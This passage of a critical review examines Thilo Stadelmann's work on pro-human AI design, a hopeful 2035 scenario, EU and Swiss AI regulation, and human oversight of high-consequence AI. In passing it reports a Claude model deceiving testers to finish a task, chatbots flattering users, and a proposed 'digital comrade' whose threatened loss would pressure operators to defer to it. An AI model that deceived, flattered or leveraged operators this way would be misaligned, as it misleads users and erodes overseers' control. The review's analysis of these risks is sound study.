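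Stadelmann is also more careful about technology in the paper than in his TEDx talk. In the talk, he says that AI is a tool and that agency stays with the user, and he credits the paper for his suggested name, "extended intelligence". But in the paper, he and his co-authors call it naive to think that people simply use neutral tools as they please, because technologies carry values and change the people who use them. This view better supports his worry about dependence, and it implies that telling users to remember their worth will not be enough.

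At the Faraday Institute, Stadelmann said that people have this worth because they are "created in the image of God". In the TEDx talk, he offers listeners a statement to say to themselves. It begins "I am wonderfully made", which echoes Psalm 139, and he associates it with the people who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration names no source for human dignity. During the 1948 debates, Brazil proposed a reference to people being made in God's image, but the drafters left it out so that countries with different beliefs could agree on the text.

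Their solution suggests that Stadelmann's argument can also work for readers who don't share his faith. Such readers can accept that people have worth that does not depend on their skills, and can find reasons for it in Kant, in human rights or in the fact that people can suffer. His line "I am more than my skillset" is compatible with all of these reasons. No advance in AI could refute it, unlike the claim that people matter because they can do what machines cannot.

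With or without an appeal to God, it does not follow that a sense of worth protects people from dependence on AI. This is a psychological claim, and he offers no evidence for it. A confident person may hand over work to AI precisely because they feel they have nothing to prove.

### Pro-human AI design

By December 2025 Stadelmann was also looking for help from product designers. *Pro-human AI design* opens with a New York Times report on ChatGPT. By his account, design choices meant to keep users engaged led to nearly 50 cases of psychosis, after which nine people were hospitalized and three died.

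His numbers match the newspaper's, but his description goes further. The reporters, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, wrote of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such crises include more than psychosis, and counting them does not prove that the chatbot caused each one. His general point about flattery holds without the stronger wording. OpenAI itself withdrew an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

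His method borrows from researchers who study how features of social media, such as the "like" button, change the way people treat each other. It has three steps:

1. Identify the properties that make people human.
2. Examine how a particular AI system, in a particular use, affects them.
3. Change the design where it does harm.

For the first step, he proposes five properties of people: they are relational and social, free and autonomous, driven to shape the world around them, embodied and limited, and in search of meaning. The designer then asks, for example, whether the product makes work meaningless or weakens someone's ability to form relationships.

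Stadelmann illustrates the idea with a writing tool. People who have to write a long text at work often discover along the way that they started with the wrong question. If a chatbot delivers the text at once, they miss this discovery and learn nothing from the task. A pro-human tool would first ask a few strategic questions to start the user thinking, and only then use its speed to help. The results of the Turkish students who received hints instead of answers suggest that this could work, at least for learners. But an experienced writer who needs a routine letter may find the questions a nuisance, and a tool that makes every user answer them would limit the autonomy it should protect.

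The property of being "limited" also needs more explanation. Stadelmann writes that becoming limitless would make us less human. But glasses, vaccines and his own hospital software all extend human limits, and a designer can't use the list to tell a good extension of those limits from a bad one.

The first worked example came from a student project at ZHAW in early 2026. In *Pro-human AI System Design*, Von Wartburg-Kottler examined how psychiatrists use SwissGPT, an assistant from Stadelmann's company AlpineAI, to write reports on their sessions. In the standard version, the system records and transcribes the conversation and writes the report, which the doctor checks. Von Wartburg-Kottler argues that doctors who check a finished text mostly react to it, instead of recalling the patient, weighing impressions and deciding what to leave open, as they would when writing the report themselves.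 Over months of routine use, this could weaken their attention to patients and their independent judgement.

Her redesign works like the text completion that programmers use. The system can still fill in plain facts such as current medication. For the patient's mental state, the doctor types a few keywords and the system uses the transcript to suggest how the sentence might continue. The doctor accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. This also makes practical sense, because AI-written reports are prone to errors in describing psychiatric symptoms.

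The project does not yet show that the redesign works. Von Wartburg-Kottler writes that she built the prototype only as an illustration and did not measure any of the effects. She did not measure, for example, how much of the time saved remains once the doctor goes back to writing. She acknowledges that doctors may start accepting suggestions without thinking, and that the design does nothing about patients who speak less freely because a machine is recording them.

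Stadelmann, Heitz and von Wartburg-Kottler make the same case in a later paper, writing in the abstract that text completion "preserves the clinician's relational and professional agency". They mention no measurements there to support such a firm claim. The list of human properties has also changed. The student project has six, including ethical responsiveness, while the paper returns to five and describes one of them as "a vocation for shaping one's world". This is not a serious problem for a young method, but the team also wants to develop a benchmark that scores how pro-human AI systems are, which will need a list that other people accept. Testing the two versions against each other with real doctors, as the student project proposes, would be more useful at this stage.

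### A hopeful 2035

*AI in 2035* describes a society in which such design has become normal. Stadelmann presents the essay as a possible future, not a forecast. He thinks people need attractive pictures of the future to work towards, and that stories of extinction and mass unemployment have crowded such pictures out.

The scenario assumes that there will be no fundamental leap towards AGI and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, will need another ten years to become commercially useful "in a general sense". It also assumes that developers will learn to design AI in a pro-human way, and that ideas from neuroscience will let AI systems keep learning after initial training, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing power.

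The story then has three overlapping phases. Between 2025 and 2028, disappointed investors cut the value of AI start-ups, and open models, which anyone can run, catch up with the big companies' models. From 2027 to 2031, public agencies begin to buy pro-human systems, and a label for them gains recognition similar to that of "organic" for food. From 2030, efficient learning methods allow small firms and community centres to train AI on modest hardware, which ends the large companies' dominance.

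Stadelmann drafted the essay with the chatbots GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He gave them his assumptions, questioned and corrected their answers over several rounds, and cut more than eight thousand words of conversation down to the final text. He was struck by how consistent their answers were. This consistency is weak evidence for the scenario, because all four started from his assumptions and had learned from much the same kind of text, and because he would expect a language model to produce a plausible story.

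He calls the assumptions "mild", meaning that AI experts consider each at least likely. It is much less certain that all three hold. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

The assumption about agents has held up worst. It was already hard to reconcile with the guide's forecast of capable personal assistants within five years, since both can be true only if such an assistant can be capable without being generally useful to a business. Then, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. For programming, then, an assumption meant to hold for ten years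 failed within one. Stadelmann can still partly defend it because he wrote "in a general sense", and the leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff in November, but a scenario that depends on agents disappointing until 2035 is no longer mild.

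## What does he ask of lawmakers and engineers?

Stadelmann's hopeful scenario for 2035 depends on governments buying and funding the right kind of AI. In his article on public policy, he asks them to start by teaching people what AI is, regulating the business models behind it, and funding research into AI that needs less data and energy and is "fundamentally prohuman".

### Three priorities for governments

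He puts education first because he expects it to reduce both dependence on AI and fear of it. It will probably work better against fear. Someone who knows that a chatbot produces likely text may stop expecting it to become conscious, but a pupil who knows this can still let it write the essay. Two suggestions in the guide address dependence more directly: more ethics and philosophy in the curriculum, and oral exams, which make it harder to pass without learning anything.

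Stadelmann wants regulators and tax authorities to look at how AI companies make money, so that society avoids the kind of damage social media caused. The goal is tech sovereignty, the freedom to choose domestic or open-source alternatives at every stage of the AI supply chain. Governments can promote it through what they buy as well as law.

Stadelmann does not say which business models lawmakers should restrict. A rule against chatbots that earn more the longer people talk to them would mainly protect users, while a rule against tying cloud customers to one company's models would mainly support sovereignty. The EU already has a law of the second kind, the Digital Markets Act, though lawmakers designed it more for search engines, app stores and social networks than for language models.

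Sovereignty "along the whole AI system value chain" is also a lot to ask of a small country. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with open training data and code, which gives Swiss authorities a domestic option. But they trained it on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Switzerland can realistically choose between models and where to run them, but it has little choice of chips.

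A preference for domestic and open-source suppliers would also help AlpineAI, the company Stadelmann co-founded. The biography under the article does not name the company and mentions only "several organizations in the digital space".

The case for his third priority, research funding, is stronger. Companies already spend enormous sums on making language models bigger, so public money can achieve more on approaches they neglect. Stadelmann works on such approaches himself, which gives him both expertise and a stake in the funding. Still, efficient AI is not automatically good for people, because a chatbot that flatters its users could do the same with a hundredth of the electricity. Funders would have to ask for efficiency and benefit to people separately.

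### Traffic law and the AI Act

In the guide, Stadelmann compares the EU's AI Act with early traffic laws. Those laws, he writes, showed what kind of world lawmakers wanted to live in. They allowed high speeds only on motorways, calmed traffic in residential areas, and required permits for vehicles and licences for drivers. He thinks the Act lacks such a vision, because in his view it contains few specific rules on how AI may be used but regulates at length what companies must document and how.

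The Act's bans are the clearest evidence against this. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine forbidden practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. These are rules on use, and they do show what kind of society lawmakers want. Eight were already in the law when Stadelmann published the guide. The ninth, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this month.

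His description fits the rules for "high-risk" AI better. These cover uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, check their data, keep records and write extensive technical documentation. But organisations that use the systems also have duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the people affected by its decisions.

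The traffic comparison supports the Act more than Stadelmann suggests. Vehicle permits depend on tests and paperwork, and driving licences are meant to keep incompetent people from driving. The Act has rough equivalents of both. None of his examples concerns car manufacturers' business models, so the comparison gives little support to the kind of regulation he would add.

A more serious weakness of the high-risk rules is that they do not apply yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the main dates are now:

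| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies need. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, and it covers quality management systems. That fits Stadelmann's complaint fairly well, because a quality management system consists largely of procedures and records.

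Other critics object more to the amount of regulation than to its target. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mostly provided more time. Stadelmann might agree about the burden, but he would add rules elsewhere.

### Switzerland's lighter approach

Switzerland is not in the EU, but Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the Act. In early 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes the update the government gave on 28 October 2026. General rules will cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and discrimination. Other changes will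 go into the laws for particular sectors where possible, and industry codes and guidelines will remain voluntary. The public consultation on the binding part should begin in spring 2027.

This plan should spare Swiss companies much of the paperwork Stadelmann dislikes. Laws for particular sectors can also require explanations only where people need them, as he advises. But the plan as reported does not cover business models, which he considers the more important subject.

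Swiss politicians also disagree about the severe risks he wants to keep out of policy. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, welcomes international rules as long as they are "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). Geneva will host the next global AI summit in June 2027, and members of parliament from all groups want it to concentrate on global AI risks, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues proposed using the summit to start work on a binding treaty. The government rejected their motion in November but partly shares the concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

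### When would a hypothetical risk count?

As long as Stadelmann treats long-term risks as hypothetical, he wants governments only to monitor them, and he would keep them out of both policy and public debate. He does not say what evidence would persuade him to stop treating them as hypothetical.

Monitoring itself needs policy, because somebody has to pay for the tests, get access to models before release and decide which results are worrying. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A government that ignored hypothetical risks altogether would have no reason to pass such a rule, and would then lack the evidence Stadelmann wants it to watch.

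Stadelmann dismisses existential risk because he sees no path to AGI. By that reasoning, one possible reason for him to reconsider would be a system that kept learning after its release and coped with unfamiliar problems in many fields. This warning would come late, though, because such a system would already be close to what he considers impossible.

Behaviour would be a better trigger. Testers can measure how often models deceive them, evade monitoring or resist being switched off, and whether safeguards prevent this. Stadelmann could accept such a trigger and still regard AI as a statistical tool. The UK AI Security Institute's test, in which a Claude model deceived outsiders to complete its task, would then count as early evidence. It would justify stricter testing and tighter limits on what such systems can access, but not yet measures against an imminent takeover.

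Governments prepare for unlikely disasters in other fields. Swiss rules require the largest dams to withstand an earthquake expected about once in 10,000 years. This shows that governments need not wait for a disaster before they make rules about it. They can't use the comparison to decide how much to spend on AI risk, because that risk is much harder to estimate than the frequency of earthquakes.

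### Thirty images of one product

Stadelmann's advice to engineers begins with errors that are already common. Stadelmann and colleagues use the example of a camera system that inspects products for defects. It judges 95 per cent of images correctly, but a large product may need 30 images. The chance of at least one mistake per product is then

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785

or 78.5 per cent. They conclude that "every use" of the system is likely to give a wrong overall result, which overstates their own figure of about four products in five.

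The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, although the paper does not mention this. If bad lighting spoiled all 30 images of some products and none of the others, the mistakes would affect only 5 per cent of products. The result is also very sensitive to accuracy. At 99.9 per cent per image, it falls to

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.030

or about 3 per cent. The example is therefore a good reason to measure errors for the whole task, but it does not show that machine learning is too unreliable for inspection.

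It also matters which mistakes the system makes. Suppose it rejects a product as soon as one image looks defective, and is wrong equally often about good and bad images. It will reject 78.5 per cent of flawless products. But a product with a single defect passes only if the system misses that defect and classifies the other 29 images correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or about 1.1 per cent. A factory could not let this system throw products away, but it could accept the products that pass and have people inspect the rest. That would save the inspectors about a fifth of their work.

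The example comes from Stadelmann's work with industry, from which he and his colleagues drew practical lessons in *Deep learning in the wild* (2018). In 2023 he wrote a paper with Paul-Philipp Luley and others on a "data-centric" development process. Data-centric development generally means improving a system mainly by collecting better examples and correcting their labels, rather than by looking for a better model. For the inspection system, that might mean taking more photographs of rare defects, including some in poor light.

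In the guide, Stadelmann advises companies to start with a costly unsolved problem and only then ask whether AI can help. A small team of volunteers who understand the technology, the application and the people involved should answer that question by experiment. His centre's projects with companies usually took one to two years because no ready-made method existed. He writes that results are possible within weeks or months where one does.

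### Why a person in the loop may not help

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr argue in their 2026 paper that when a mistake could kill someone, the usual safeguard of letting a person make the final decision is often not enough. They focus on high-consequence AI, meaning uses in which errors cannot be undone and may lead to loss of life or property. These are above all uses in the armed forces, but also in the operation of critical networks.

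The problem is that operators come to rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. When 99 out of 100 are right, an operator learns that agreeing is nearly always correct. Monitoring is also boring, checking takes time, and superiors may want quick decisions. After a while the operator approves everything, including the one recommendation that is wrong. Stadelmann already raised this concern, based on psychological research, in an earlier draft he wrote alone.

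Stadelmann and colleagues ask for meaningful human control, in which the person overseeing a system can change the outcome and carry responsibility for it. Oversight helps most when operators have enough time, can judge the result independently and have a clear way to object. Without these conditions, they can make things worse by causing delays or overruling a correct answer.

People also have to know what kinds of mistakes to expect. A system may classify a place as suspicious with high confidence because it resembles earlier cases, although the place's use has since changed. Another may flag sudden changes but miss a slow one because its training didn't mark slow change as important. An operator who understands how the system learned can watch for both mistakes.

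Since no one can check everything, the authors recommend concentrating on anomalies, borderline cases and irreversible decisions. This is sensible but may miss a model's worst mistakes. The authors themselves say that a model cannot detect its own errors, so even the worst may look ordinary. Operators should also check a random sample of ordinary cases to see how often this happens.

### Learning together

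The paper's main remedy is co-learning, an idea from a European research project on running critical networks. The operator's feedback trains the system, and the system explains its suggestions to the operator. Over many rounds, each adapts to the other. The authors expect this to keep operators interested and teach them when they can rely on the system.

They propose special laboratories for this, in which teams rehearse realistic situations with the system. The laboratory records what happens, and engineers later use the recordings to adjust the model. The team learns when the system tends to fail. Organisations could also use the records to improve their procedures and check who was responsible for what.

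Rehearsing failures, as pilots do in flight simulators, is a good idea even if the AI learns nothing from it. Training the system on its operators is riskier, because it may learn their blind spots along with their preferences, or learn to make suggestions they like. Stadelmann criticises chatbots for this kind of flattery. The paper reports no trial of the scheme, and its authors acknowledge that training could make operators overconfident.

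They summarise their advice in five principles with the acronym GUARD:

| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Governance | Specify who may authorise, pause and override the system, and who reviews it when conditions change |
| Uphold Human Dignity | Require a one-sentence human reason for serious decisions, beyond the system's output, and protect the option to pause or defer |
| Anticipate Error | Teach everyone involved the basics of machine learning, show the system's uncertainty where possible, and check whether conditions have changed |
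| Retain Human Agency | Set up co-learning laboratories, and require a cross-check, an alternative explanation or a second reviewer for designated outputs |
| Document Accountability | Record the output, its uncertainty and a brief reason for the decision |

These are useful instructions, but an organisation would still have to decide how much time a check needs, how much uncertainty calls for a second reviewer and how heavy an operator's workload may be. The paper sets no thresholds and leaves them to future research. Without them, the safeguards can themselves become a formality, for example if a tired operator pastes the same one-sentence reason into every record.

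GUARD also makes Stadelmann's complaint about the AI Act look less fair, since two of GUARD's five principles require written records. The Act's rules on human oversight even address GUARD's main concern. They require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, and override or stop the systems. GUARD could be most useful for purely military systems, which the Act does not cover.

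The paper describes a "digital comrade", an AI assistant that trains with a team until it is valuable to that team and useless to anyone else. If the team ignores its advice too often, the assistant may "disintegrate". The authors, who call the scenario speculative, think the fear of losing the assistant would make people more likely to follow its ethical recommendations.

This is hard to reconcile with Stadelmann's warnings against treating machines like people. According to a footnote, such language is meant figuratively, but the scheme works only if the team really would feel the loss. The scheme also undermines the human control that the paper is meant to protect. Operators who may lose a valuable tool by disagreeing with it have a strong reason to agree, even when they think it is wrong.

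### Could someone certify such a system?

Certification is a formal check, usually by an independent body, that a system meets stated requirements. Stadelmann's traffic comparison includes vehicle permits, and his 2035 scenario imagines a label for pro-human products, but neither the policy article nor GUARD sets out a procedure for certifying AI. Ricardo Chavarriaga and other colleagues of Stadelmann's at ZHAW developed a certification scheme with the Swiss company CertX in a project called certAInty. Stadelmann thanks Chavarriaga for his comments on both the policy article and the 2026 paper, but the scheme is not evidence of Stadelmann's own views.

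His explanation of machine learning shows how limited any certificate would be. Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples they kept out of training, and assume that later inputs will be similar. To be 95 per cent confident that the inspection system is wrong about fewer than one image in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent images without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For one in a million, the tester would need about three million. A new camera or a new type of defect could still make the result worthless.

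Co-learning adds another difficulty, because every round of training changes the system that the tester approved. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system may keep learning without a new assessment if the provider defined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. It would be hard to define in advance how a system will adapt to a particular team's habits. It would be safer to freeze the model after each round of training and test it again before anyone relies on it.
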